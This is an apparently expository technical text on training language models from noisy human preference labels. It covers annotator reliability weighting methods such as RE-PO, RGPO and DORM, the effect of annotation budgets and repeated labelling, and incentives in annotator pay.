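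A further option puts the error rate into the prediction. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use the loss

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,m+\varepsilon(1-m)\big],$$

which has the same form as Crowd-BT. When the model gives A's label only 20%, the pull is 0.09, compared with 0.42 for a softened label. The loss therefore gives little influence to labels that contradict a confident model, and it reverses a label only if $\varepsilon$ exceeds one half. *ROPO* (2024) has a similar aim. It adds a term to the DPO loss that tempers the pull of labels the model strongly disagrees with.

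Xu and colleagues estimate a separate $\varepsilon$ for every pair without using annotator identities. The estimate depends on the lengths of the two answers, the probability the model assigns to each, and the size of the gap between the model's scores for them. These features are the same whichever answer the annotator chose, so the method can learn that labels on pairs of unequal length are often wrong, but it can't learn that the errors favour the longer answer, as correcting A's length habit would require.

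### When scaling wears off

Byrd and Lipton (2018) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that scaling the loss by weights matters early in training, but that the effect diminishes over successive passes through the data if the network can fit every training example. Weights determine which examples the network favors when examples conflict. Most preference pairs have a single label, so a large enough network can memorize both A's mistakes and B's correct labels because those labels don't conflict.

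A simplified case shows this. Suppose the model can adjust its score gap for each pair independently, and B's labels have a weight of 0.80 and A's have 0.24. By the time the model gives B's labels a probability of 95%, it gives A's labels 85%. When B's reach 99%, A's reach 97%. The model learns A's mistakes more slowly because of the lower weight, but it still learns them. Softened labels avoid this problem because the loss rises if the model's probability goes past the target.

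Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain the effect mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), their result shows that weights can still influence how well the model generalizes when the number of training steps is limited. Preference training usually makes only a few passes over the data, so the weights' fading influence may be less of a problem than in longer training. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of the weights' influence, but dropout did not. They were unhappy with this remedy because nobody knows how much regularization corresponds to a given weight.

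Developers should also divide the weights by their average before training. With $2p-1$ weights, the average label in the running example has a weight of 0.29, which under plain gradient descent would have the same effect as cutting the learning rate by 71%. A comparison with unweighted training would then measure the combined effect of the weighting and the lower effective learning rate. Dividing by the average gives A's labels a weight of 0.83 and B's a weight of 2.75, and keeps the ratio between them the same.

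### Effective sample size and caps on volume

Uneven weights make the result depend more heavily on fewer labels. The effective sample size measures by how much:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted labels that would leave the same amount of random error, if all labels were equally good. In the running example, weights of $2p-1$ give an effective sample size of $3{,}200^2/1{,}216$, or about 8,400, for the 11,000 labels.

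| Weighting | Effective sample size | Information, in perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| Every label equal | 11,000 | 931 |
| $2p-1$ | 8,400 | 1,216 |
| $\log(p/(1-p))$ | 7,000 | 1,191 |
| A and B equal overall | 3,600 | 983 |
| B only | 1,000 | 640 |

Equal weights give the largest effective sample size but waste information by ignoring B's greater accuracy, so a larger effective sample size isn't always better. The figure is useful for measuring what the developer would lose if the accuracy estimates were wrong. If B were no better than A, the $2p-1$ weights would lose 23% of the information that equal weights preserve, and giving A and B equal total weight would lose 67%.

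A cap on how much any one annotator can contribute in total protects against a different risk, that a busy annotator has a habit nobody has noticed. With a cap of 2,000 labels, A would have two-thirds of the total weight and B one-third. Discarding 8,000 of A's labels would leave information worth 546 perfect labels. Keeping all 10,000 at a weight of 0.2 each gives A the same share but preserves the equivalent of 1,170, because A's random errors average out over more labels. Developers should therefore apply caps by lowering weights rather than discarding labels.

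A cap has to be strict to counter a systematic habit. If A always picks the longer answer, the pooled labels favour the wrong answer on prompts where the shorter one is better, unless the cap keeps A's total weight below that of 800 labels. If A's errors were random instead, that cap would leave information worth 925 perfect labels, slightly less than no weighting and 24% less than the best weights. That loss is reasonable for a developer who cannot detect the habit.

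### RE-PO

The methods described so far take each annotator's accuracy as given or ignore it. *RE-PO* (robust enhanced policy optimization; Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates it during training. It uses EM, as Dawid and Skene did, but checks each label against the model's own prediction instead of other people's votes, so it can run even if no two annotators judge the same pair.

The developer first gives every annotator the same starting accuracy, 90% in the main experiments. The paper writes accuracy as $\eta$; here it is $p_k$ for annotator $k$. For each label in a batch, RE-PO then calculates the probability that the label is correct, given the model's prediction and the annotator's record:

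$$w=\frac{m\,p_k}{m\,p_k+(1-m)(1-p_k)}.$$

This posterior probability is easiest to follow in odds, because the model's odds for the label are multiplied by the annotator's odds of being right. Suppose the model gives an observed label a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. If the annotator is 90% accurate, the annotator's odds are 9 to 1, so the combined odds are 9 to 4 and the posterior is 0.69. If the annotator is 60% accurate, the annotator's odds are 3 to 2, so the combined odds are 3 to 8 and the posterior is 0.27.

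RE-PO uses the posterior $w$ as the target in a softened loss, $-w\log m-(1-w)\log(1-m)$. The pull is $w-m$, which is 0.49 for the 90% annotator and 0.07 for the 60% annotator, compared with 0.80 for both under ordinary DPO. After updating the language model on each batch, RE-PO updates its estimate of each annotator's accuracy, giving a weight of 0.9 to the old estimate and 0.1 to the average posterior of that annotator's labels in the batch. If that average is 0.69 for a 90% annotator, the estimate falls to 88%.

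A label reverses the direction of training only when $w$ is smaller than $m$, which happens only when the annotator's estimated accuracy is below 50%. Cao and colleagues describe labels with very low posteriors as flipping the direction of training, but this is not literally true for most annotators. Even the 60% annotator's doubtful label moves training slightly towards the annotator's choice. Its gradient equals that of the loss in *When Human Preferences Flip*, with $\varepsilon$ equal to the annotator's error rate.

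Each batch supplies a tenth of the new estimate, so recent labels dominate it. Even with 10,000 labels, A's estimate would be only a little steadier than that of an annotator with a few hundred. Estimates for annotators with very few labels stay close to the starting value, which is a crude form of shrinkage.

### Why RE-PO depends on the model's calibration

Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to each annotator's true accuracy from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that each update uses all the data and that the model is perfectly calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often people would prefer each answer if nobody made mistakes. It also requires that some of those probabilities differ from 50%.

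A miscalibrated model produces wrong estimates of annotator accuracy even with unlimited data. Suppose people would prefer the better answer 80% of the time on every pair, and an annotator records their own preference correctly 90% of the time. That annotator picks the better answer on 74% of pairs. If an overconfident model gives the better answer a 99% chance of being preferred, RE-PO will estimate the annotator's accuracy at about 74%, because it treats ordinary differences of opinion as mistakes. If an underconfident model gives it a 70% chance, RE-PO will estimate the accuracy at 100%.

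The start of training is also a weak point. In DPO, the model starts out identical to the frozen reference model, so $m$ is 0.5 for every label and every posterior equals the starting accuracy. All labels therefore have the same influence in the first updates, and the annotators with the most labels influence the model most. If A always picks the longer answer, the model may learn to favour length, which would raise the estimate of A's accuracy and lower the estimate of B's. Dawid and Skene's method fails in the same way when a habit is common among annotators.

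Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could make RE-PO trust wrong labels. They saw no sign of this in their experiments, which began with models already trained to follow instructions. In a controlled test, they treated GPT-4o's choices as the truth, made copies of a dataset to represent annotators and added increasing amounts of noise. RE-PO's estimates of annotator accuracy stayed close to the true values with one and with two simulated annotators. Such synthetic noise is easier to detect than an annotator's habit that the model can learn.

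The starting accuracy mattered more in practice than the theorem implies. Cao and colleagues evaluated models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an automatic judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The main measure is the length-controlled win rate, the share of comparisons the model wins after adjusting for the judge's bias toward long answers. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 35.5% with a starting accuracy of 90%, but between 30.9% and 31.4% with starting values of 99%, 75% and 55%. Ordinary DPO scored 28.5%, so every setting helped, but most of the 7-point gain at 90% depended on choosing that value. The main results use this best setting, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

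### What RE-PO's results say about annotators

The most relevant test uses MultiPref, a dataset that identifies its 227 annotators. RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B from 36.7% with ordinary DPO to 41.1%, and that of Mistral-7B from 28.8% to 31.8%. The improvement for Llama-3-8B was similar under a different automatic judge, from 36.3% to 40.4%, so the gain doesn't depend on a single judge.

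The main experiments, on data built from UltraFeedback prompts, cannot test annotator weighting because the datasets don't record who gave each label. Cao and colleagues instead treated all the labels as the work of one virtual annotator, arguing that one annotator with the average accuracy can stand in for a mixed group. This leaves out the differences between people that annotator weights are meant to capture. With a single accuracy for everyone, a label's posterior depends only on how well the label fits the model's prediction.

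| Training data | Model | Ordinary DPO | DPO with RE-PO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, one virtual annotator | Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 35.5% | 7.0 |
| UltraFeedback, one virtual annotator | Llama-3-8B | 40.8% | 44.1% | 3.3 |
| MultiPref, 227 annotators | Mistral-7B | 28.8% | 31.8% | 3.0 |
| MultiPref, 227 annotators | Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 41.1% | 4.4 |

RE-PO helped about as much without annotator identities as with them. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but correcting individual labels may account for much of the MultiPref gain. Cao and colleagues didn't train on MultiPref with one accuracy shared by all annotators, which would have separated this effect from that of estimating each annotator's accuracy.

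An example from UltraFeedback shows the kind of label that RE-PO discounts. A prompt asked for a topic category as a single number and nothing else. The preferred answer gave the right number, then continued with a long series of unrelated problems, some solved wrongly. The rejected answer gave the same number and a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% probability that the label was correct, and spotting the problem required no information about the annotator.

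Simpler corrections had mixed results on the same data. rDPO scored 28.1% on Mistral-7B and 37.3% on Llama-3-8B, below ordinary DPO on both. Softening every label by the same amount usually did worse than RE-PO but beat it in two of eight comparisons. RE-PO increased training time by about 11% on average, so training time is unlikely to be the deciding factor in choosing a method.

### RGPO

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* proposes reliability-guided preference optimization (RGPO), which estimates reliability before training and needs several people to judge each pair. It works as follows:

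1. Convert each person's judgement into a vote for the first answer, the second answer or a tie.
2. Run Dawid and Skene's method on the votes to estimate a confusion matrix for each annotator and the probability of each possible label for each pair.
3. Average the three accuracies on the diagonal of an annotator's matrix to get a reliability score.
4. Give each pair its most probable label, and drop the pair if that label is a tie.
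5. Calculate a loss weight for each remaining pair from how strongly the annotators agree, counting each person in proportion to their reliability.
6. Train with DPO or a similar method, multiplying each pair's loss by its weight.

Step 5 leaves out people who voted for a tie. If $P$ is the share of the remaining reliability on one side, the agreement score is

$$s = 1+P\log_2 P+(1-P)\log_2(1-P),$$

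which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The loss weight is $\tfrac12\big(\tanh(s/\lambda)+1\big)$, with $\lambda=1$ by default.

Suppose five people vote 3–2, and the three in the majority have reliabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, against 0.5 and 0.4 for the other two. The majority has 2.1 of the total reliability of 3.0, so $P=0.7$ and $s=0.12$. The loss weight is 0.56, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous vote. If all five were equally reliable, the weight would be 0.51. Reliability therefore makes little difference to the loss weight in this case, and an evenly split pair still gets more than half the weight of a unanimous one.

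An annotator who always finds the better answer when there is one, but never calls a tie, gets a reliability score of only 67%, even though step 4 removes the inferred ties from training. This may be one reason the average on MultiPref was just 0.646, while RE-PO's estimates for most of the same annotators were close to 100%. A few people scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled very few pairs. Shrinkage would have kept their scores closer to the average.

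### Where RGPO's gains come from

The RGPO team trained two models on MultiPref and on a version of HelpSteer2 with several judgements per pair. It combined RGPO with DPO and with SimPO and IPO, two related methods with different loss functions. The baselines combined the votes without regard to reliability. Length-controlled win rates rose in all 12 comparisons, and the paper marks eight of the increases as statistically significant.

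| Dataset and training method | Llama-3-8B: baseline → RGPO | Qwen2.5-7B: baseline → RGPO |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.55% → 38.30% | 50.82% → 51.95% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.45% → 63.29% | 73.09% → 80.05% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.04% → 42.94% | 54.56% → 55.82% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.78% → 31.82% | 44.34% → 46.42% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.62% → 40.32% | 31.01% → 38.46% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.72% → 38.78% | 47.56% → 48.19% |

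The largest gain was over ordinary SimPO training on HelpSteer2, which had lowered Llama-3-8B's win rate from 30.28% to 28.62%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, RGPO improved 10 of the 12 results and slightly lowered the other two.

An ablation, which removes one part of the method at a time, shows which part matters. It uses Llama-3-8B and DPO on MultiPref.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
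|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.55% | 43.7% |
| Loss weighting alone | 35.77% | 42.5% |
| Reliability-based labels alone | 37.48% | 45.4% |
| Both | 38.30% | 46.6% |

Loss weighting alone had almost no effect, while the reliability-based labels gave about 70% of the full gain on AlpacaEval 2. This fits the 3–2 vote, where reliability barely changed the weight. More aggressive weights didn't help either. When the team used $s$ itself as the weight, which would give the 3–2 vote 0.12 and a unanimous vote 1, the win rate was 35.54%, no better than ordinary DPO and below the result with the reliability-based labels alone. Those weights were also smaller overall, so the model may simply have learned less.

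The best length-controlled win rate, 39.08%, came from setting $\lambda$ to 3, which compresses all the weights to between 0.50 and 0.66. But intermediate values of $\lambda$ did worse, and results ranged from 36.07% to 39.08% with no clear trend. That range is slightly wider than RGPO's whole gain over DPO, and the paper lists only one random seed, so small differences between these settings mean little.

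RGPO's labels may have improved as much from dropping pairs as from giving more weight to annotators it estimated to be more reliable. On MultiPref, the share of pairs it inferred to be ties, and therefore dropped, rose from 12% to 29%, so it trained on 19% fewer pairs. The smaller dataset explains the 19% cut in training time per pass, which the paper attributes to more focused optimization.

To rule out filtering as the explanation, the team trained DPO after removing labels whose annotators said they were not confident or were guessing. This raised the win rate only to 36.08%. But this filter removed just 4% of the labels, far fewer than RGPO did, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a developer dropped an equal number of contested pairs without estimating annotators' reliability.

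The HelpSteer2 results are even weaker evidence about annotators. That dataset has no annotator identifiers, so the team treated each score's position in its list as a separate annotator. The first score in every list went to annotator 0, the second to annotator 1, and so on up to six. The team discloses this and notes that the positions differ in their average scores and estimated reliability, which ranges from 0.479 to 0.699. Those differences could have other causes, such as a project collecting extra scores only for contested pairs. The gains on HelpSteer2 suggest that RGPO can clean up noisy data, but they can't show that it identifies reliable people.

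### DORM

If much of the benefit comes from finding bad data, a developer might not need to know who the annotators are. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) weights the training data for reward models without using annotator identities, and learns from ratings of individual answers on qualities such as helpfulness.

In the first stage, the reward model scores each answer several times while dropout randomly switches off parts of the network. The variance of the scores, $u$, measures the model's uncertainty. A second number, $q$, measures how far the average score is from the human rating, relative to the spread of the scores. The starting weight, $\exp(u-\gamma q)$, is higher for data the model is uncertain about and lower for data that contradict its prediction. The parameter $\gamma$ controls how much disagreement lowers the weight.

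This is meant to separate hard examples from wrong ones. In a test on HelpSteer2, answers that people had rated almost equally averaged 0.23 for $u$ and 0.34 for $q$, while answers with artificial noise in their ratings averaged 0.14 and 0.62. With $\gamma=1$, these averages would give the two groups weights of 0.90 and 0.62. RGPO treats close cases in almost the opposite way, since it gives less weight to pairs on which people disagree. However, DORM's starting weights share RE-PO's weakness, because a good rating looks like an error if the model is wrong.

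The second stage guards against this. The developer sets aside a validation set with trustworthy labels, and DORM repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the reward model's loss on that set. It gives more weight to data that lower this loss and less to data that raise it. A penalty keeps the weights near their starting values.

A DORM reward model trained on 50,000 examples and validated on 5,000 scored 90.5% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. Another model trained on about 585,000 examples scored 90.4%. Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence of efficiency, but a third model in their comparison scored 89.9% with only 20,000 examples, so the amount of data explains little about these rankings.

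In DORM's ablation, ordinary training scored 85.3%, the starting weights alone 86.4%, validation-based weights alone 89.1%, and both together 90.2%. The ordinary model also trained on the trusted validation examples. Their labels therefore helped more when DORM used them to set weights than when ordinary training included them as data, although DORM's updates also train the model directly on the validation set. Increasing the validation set from 3,500 to 10,000 examples raised the score from 90.2% to 91.5%.

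DORM's average score also fell less than ordinary training's when the team deliberately reversed the preferences in 10,000 of the 50,000 training examples. It dropped from 69.5% to 65.6%, while ordinary training's dropped from 66.8% to 62.0%. These runs used 10,000 clean validation examples, which many projects would struggle to obtain, and a smaller model.

Although DORM's formulas give every example its own weight, the implementation assigns one weight to each of five source datasets to save computation. It therefore can't give good annotators more weight than bad ones in the same dataset. During training, HelpSteer2's weight rose from 0.26 to 0.32, while the weight of OffsetBias, a dataset designed to counter common biases in automatic judges, fell from 0.16 to 0.06.

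A developer with annotator identifiers could change that by treating each person's labels as a separate dataset. The second stage would learn one weight per annotator, with gold questions as the validation set. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. This approach would avoid RGPO's need for several votes on each pair and RE-PO's reliance on the model as the judge. But the weights would be only as good as the gold questions, which would again need to include pairs where the shorter answer is better.

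## Spending a budget on more labels or better ones

Weighting annotators gets more out of the labels a developer already has, but the developer also has to decide which labels to buy. The same money can pay for many quick judgements or a few careful ones. Many cheap labels are often the better buy, provided the annotators make different mistakes.

### The price of information

On close comparisons, a label from an annotator with accuracy $p$ carries $(2p-1)^2$ times as much information as a perfect label. Dividing a label's price by this number gives the cost of getting as much information as one perfect label provides. Suppose a crowd label costs 50 cents, and a label from an expert who is right 90% of the time costs 8 dollars.

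| Annotator | Accuracy | Price per label (dollars) | Cost of one perfect label's information (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker | 55% | 0.50 | 50.00 |
| Crowdworker | 60% | 0.50 | 12.50 |
| Crowdworker (A) | 62% | 0.50 | 8.68 |
| Crowdworker | 75% | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Expert (B) | 90% | 8.00 | 12.50 |

The crowd and the expert cost the same for a given amount of information when the crowd's accuracy is 60%. At 62%, the crowd is cheaper, even though each expert label carries 11 times as much information. Small differences in accuracy have a large effect on cost near 50%, and at 55% the crowd costs four times as much as the expert for the same amount of information. As models improve, generalists' accuracy may fall toward 50%, since two advanced proofs may look equally convincing to a layperson. This gives developers a reason to replace generalists with specialists.

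The break-even point rises to 64% if checking and administration add 50 cents to every label. It also rises to 64% if the pairs are clear enough that a careful judge would choose the better answer 95% of the time, because wrong labels do more damage on clear pairs. Sometimes the limit is time, for example when a fixed team has to label a new model's answers before the next round of training. If a crowdworker takes 2 minutes per pair and an expert takes 10, an hour of either's work is equally informative when the crowdworker is 68% accurate.

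### What extra volume cannot fix

These figures assume that annotators make their mistakes independently. If the errors of any two annotators have a correlation of $r$, then $n$ labels on the same pair are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, ten labels are worth about 5 and a hundred are worth about 9. No number of labels is worth more than 10.

Shared errors do even more harm in training. A budget of 8,000 dollars buys 1,000 expert labels, equivalent to 640 perfect ones, or 16,000 crowd labels at 62% accuracy, equivalent to 922 perfect ones if the errors are random. But if every crowdworker picks the longer answer, the 6,080 labels on prompts where the shorter answer is better are all wrong. Doubling the budget doubles the number of wrong labels and makes the reward model more confident in ranking the worse answer higher on those prompts.

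Splitting the money evenly doesn't solve this, because the developer would get 3,040 wrong crowd labels and only 171 correct expert ones on the same kind of prompt. The developer would do better to spend 160 dollars on 20 expert labels for pairs where the shorter answer looks better. Those labels would expose the habit, and the developer could then rewrite the instructions or offer pairs of equal length.

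Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators comparing pairs of answers from HelpSteer2 preferred the second answer on 41.6% of tasks and the first on 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or people may favour what they read last. If reading order is the cause, hiring more annotators won't help, but showing the answers in random order would cancel the bias at almost no cost.

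### One label or several

A developer with money for three labels can buy three opinions on one pair or one opinion on each of three pairs. Getting three opinions on one pair gives a more reliable label, but getting one opinion on each covers more pairs. The table compares the two options on close comparisons, combining the three opinions by majority vote and measuring information as the equivalent number of perfect labels.

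| Annotators' accuracy | Accuracy of a majority of three | Information from one pair labelled three times | Information from three pairs labelled once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 70% | 78.4% | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 97.2% | 0.89 | 1.92 |

If new pairs are free, labelling each one once is better at every level of annotator accuracy. Repeated labelling can be better when pairs cost money to prepare. If annotators are 70% accurate, three labels per pair become better value once preparing a pair costs about as much as a single label. If they are 90% accurate, preparation has to cost about four times as much as a label. A developer who pays specialists to write difficult prompts should therefore have several crowdworkers label each pair, while one who generates prompts automatically and pays experts to judge them should usually get one label per pair.

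Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, tested this choice on 12 classification datasets. They reversed some correct labels at random to simulate annotators of a given accuracy, then trained decision trees on the resulting labels. In one set of tests, annotators were 60% accurate and a new example cost three times as much as a label. Buying five labels for every example and taking the majority beat single labelling on 11 datasets and tied on the other.

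Repeated labelling sometimes improved the model more than labelling new examples, even when the new examples were free. On a mushroom dataset with 100 examples and labels that were 60% accurate, extra labels on those examples helped more than the same number of labels on new ones. With 50 examples and 80% accurate labels, new examples were better. Sheng and colleagues explain that repetition helps more once the learning curve has flattened, because noise then limits the model more than a shortage of examples does. The calculation above leaves this out because it assumes that a model keeps averaging out random errors as the data grow.

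Keeping the split votes instead of reducing them to a majority also helped at 60% accuracy but made no difference at 80%. The researchers entered each example once for every answer it had received and weighted the copies by their share of the votes.

### When one label is enough

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) reached a different conclusion because its method can estimate annotators' accuracy without repeated labels. Like RE-PO, the method scores each worker against a model's predictions and uses the scores to correct the labels, but it finishes training the model before each round of scoring. Two rounds were enough in the experiments. Standard EM can't estimate accuracy from one label per item, because workers' labels never conflict and every worker appears perfectly accurate.

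For two-way choices, Khetan and colleagues prove a bound on the model's extra error. With a fixed number of labels and $r$ of them on each item, the bound is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt r}{1-2\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the average probability that the combined labels leave on the wrong answer. Extra labels per item lower $\beta$, but they also leave fewer items, which is why $\sqrt r$ appears on top. If all workers are equally accurate and the method has estimated their accuracy correctly, the factor works out as follows.

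| Accuracy | One label per item | Three labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.25 | 4.67 |
| 82.5% | 2.37 | 2.38 |
| 90% | 1.56 | 1.93 |

A smaller factor is better, so single labelling is the better choice above an accuracy of about 82.5%, the threshold that Khetan and colleagues give. B is well above it and A is far below. Many preference datasets may be just below it, since Liu, Wang and colleagues cite reports of noise rates above 20%. But the threshold comes from a worst-case bound for one loss, and single labelling did better at much lower accuracies in the experiments. In tests on small images in ten categories, one label per image gave the lowest error even when only a fifth of the simulated workers knew the answers and the rest guessed.

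The result also held for real crowdworkers who marked the objects in photographs. With a budget of 35,000 annotations, annotating as many images as possible once each produced the best model. With all nine annotations per image, the new method barely beat standard EM, with an F1 of 0.451 against 0.447. Majority vote scored 0.433, and the final, corrected labels scored 0.512. The method is therefore most useful when labels are sparse.

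The conditions are demanding because new items must cost nothing, each worker must label many of them, and the model must be good enough to serve as the judge. The last condition is the hardest to meet with preference labels, because guesses are hard to recognize in a two-way choice and a model can learn its annotators' habits. A sensible compromise is to have three people label a random tenth of the pairs and one person label each of the rest. For the same number of labels, this covers 17% fewer pairs but provides the overlap needed to compare annotators.

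### Choosing which pairs to label again

Extra labels help more on some pairs than on others. Sheng and colleagues found that choosing the pairs with the most evenly split votes wastes money. In the long run, this rule did worse than giving every example the same number of labels, because it kept returning to a small group of examples. How evenly the votes split is a poor guide to whether the majority is right, because it ignores the number of votes. If annotators are 60% accurate, a 600 to 400 majority is almost certainly right, but three annotators who all agree could easily be wrong.

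Their better rule scores each example by the probability that the majority is wrong, starting from no assumption about the labels' quality. The score is 0.31 for a vote of two to one, 0.06 for three to none, and practically zero for 600 to 400. The best version combined this score with the model's own uncertainty by taking the square root of their product, so an example got more labels only if both its votes and the model's prediction were uncertain. All four strategies in the table started with three labels per example, from annotators with 60% accuracy.

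| How the next labels were assigned | Average model accuracy over 12 datasets |
|---|---|
| Equally | 73.65% |
| By uncertainty in the votes | 76.35% |
| By the model's uncertainty | 78.77% |
| By both | 79.46% |

Later work supports the same conclusion. *ActiveLab* (2023) compared a strategy that only labelled new examples with one that could also relabel old ones, and the difference in accuracy was larger when annotators were noisier. The two strategies also used different rules for choosing examples, so relabelling may not explain the whole difference. According to *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026), checking labels at random reduces noise, but targeting doubtful labels works better. The paper's mathematical model assumes that errors are rare and independent, which is more realistic for experts answering clear questions than for crowdworkers comparing chatbot answers.

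These methods don't address real disagreement about which answer is better. Sheng and colleagues assumed that every example has one correct label and is equally hard, and left correlated errors to later research. But if half of all people prefer each answer, the vote will stay close however many labels the developer buys. The developer should therefore set a limit, such as five labels per pair, and record the split or drop the pair if the vote is still close.

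### What the HelpSteer2 data suggest

*HelpSteer2-Preference* is a small dataset that took a lot of labour to make. The data company Scale AI assigned each pair of answers to three to five annotators, who rated both answers on several qualities, then said which was better, by how much and why. They couldn't call a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

The team then kept the three most similar judgements on each pair and averaged them. It dropped 10% of the pairs because even those three judgements were too far apart, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs, so each remaining pair took at least four judgements to produce, on average.

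Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.489 for the raw judgements to 0.878 after filtering. Wang and colleagues treat this as evidence of reliable data, but much of the increase was inevitable, because removing outliers and pairs that still looked contested would raise agreement even among random answers.

Results from trained models are more persuasive. Wang and colleagues cite earlier tests on the hardest chat questions in RewardBench, where guessing scores 50%. Reward models built on Llama-3-70B scored no more than 60% after training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, on OpenAssistant or on the first HelpSteer dataset. The same base model scored above 80% with HelpSteer2. But the datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labels, so careful annotation can't explain the whole gap.

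Asking annotators for more detail also helped, though not always. Multiplying each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference raised a reward model's RewardBench score from 91.5% to 92.7%. The written reasons were less useful for training. Models that learned to write a justification before choosing scored 88.1%, compared with 90.0% for models that learned only to name the better answer. Writing reasons may still make annotators more careful, but this comparison doesn't measure that.

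### Human checks on millions of labels

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million existing preference pairs and used a small amount of careful human work to clean them, keeping 26 million. Their method has two stages.

In the first, people check a limited number of pairs under strict rules. They must use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they make the final judgement. A reward model trains on pairs labelled by language models, and the team tests it on the pairs that people checked. For each checked pair, the system retrieves similar unchecked ones. It retrieves eight if the reward model chose the wrong answer, and fewer the more confident the model was in the correct one, such as four at a probability of 60% and one at 90%. Language models then label the new pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples.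 The cycle ran eight times and produced about a million pairs.

The second stage involves no people. A pair stays in the dataset if the reward model agrees with its existing label. Otherwise, language models decide. Another reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, provides a further test, which about 5 million pairs passed without new labelling.

In an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the team's starting model. The model kept improving as the team added more cleaned pairs, or more rejected pairs with their labels reversed. A model trained on 1.8% of the full mixture, about 290,000 pairs, beat the previous best open reward model, which was almost nine times as large.

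In smaller tests on the first cycle, human filtering raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points over the starting model, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1. Giving the language models similar human-checked examples added 0.9 points compared with giving them none. The results also depended on how people worked.

| What the human annotators had | Average score | Gain over starting model |
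|---|---|---|
| Conversation and two answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full rules, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each group of labels covered a different set of pairs, and models trained on those sets had differed by up to 0.6 points beforehand. The gain of 0.4 could therefore be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that. Annotators with ordinary instructions may add very little to already filtered data. However, the full rules probably take much longer to follow, and the test compares gains per label rather than per hour or dollar.

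Dataset size still matters after cleaning. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also tested the 70-billion-parameter reward model that Wang and colleagues had trained on a small, carefully built dataset and released. It scored 93.9% on RewardBench, close to the 96.4% of Skywork's best 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million pairs. Across seven benchmarks, though, it averaged 71.6%, compared with 85.8% for the Skywork model.

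### Sending hard pairs to experts

Skywork's system sends pairs that the reward model handles poorly to language models, but a developer could send difficult pairs to experts instead. Suppose two crowdworkers with 75% accuracy label each pair, and an expert decides only when they disagree. If their errors are independent, the crowdworkers agree on 62.5% of pairs and are right on 90% of those. If the expert is right on 90% of the rest, overall accuracy is 90%, and the average cost is 4 dollars per pair, compared with 8 dollars if the expert labeled every pair.

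This is a good way to build gold questions or a validation set, where each label has to be right. It is a poor buy for ordinary training data, because the same 4 dollars would pay for one crowd label on each of eight pairs. Those eight labels are together worth two perfect labels, while the routed pair is worth only 0.64 of one.

The saving also depends on experts doing well on the pairs on which crowdworkers disagree. The experts in MultiPref disagreed with each other on half of all items. If the expert's accuracy on contested pairs were 70%, overall accuracy would fall to 82.5%. If two crowdworkers both pick the longer answer when it is worse, they will agree and the expert will never see the mistake. A random sample of the pairs on which crowdworkers agree should therefore go to the expert too.

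### Speed and pay per label

An annotator who works twice as fast can be less accurate and still produce as much information per hour. Someone who is normally right 90% of the time needs to be right at least 78% of the time at the faster speed, and someone who is normally right 70% of the time needs at least 64%.

The payment method determines who benefits from the extra speed. With hourly pay, the developer gets twice as many labels for the same money, so a small loss of accuracy may be acceptable. With pay per label, the annotator's hourly income doubles, but the developer pays the same price for worse labels. In the first example, this halves the information per dollar. Khetan and colleagues suggest that paying per answer encourages people to sacrifice accuracy for speed, though their experiments didn't test this.

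*A Glimpse Far into the Future* showed that fast annotators are not always careless on image tasks, but an annotator comparing long responses can save far more time by reading only the first paragraph. To find out whether speed lowers accuracy, a developer can time each person on gold questions and compare the accuracy of their fast and slow answers. The questions need to be similar in length and difficulty, since people answer easy questions quickly and correctly, which would make speed look harmless.

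Small fines are unlikely to stop people from guessing. Suppose a careful judgement takes 3 minutes and a guess takes 30 seconds. At 50 cents per label, careful work pays 10 dollars an hour and guessing pays 60. If 5% of items are gold questions and careful annotators get 98% of them right, the fine for each mistake would have to be about 17 dollars to offset the value of the time that guessing saves. Few annotators would accept that risk for a 50-cent task. Paying by the hour, and offering further work to people who pass the checks, gives annotators a stronger reason to be careful.

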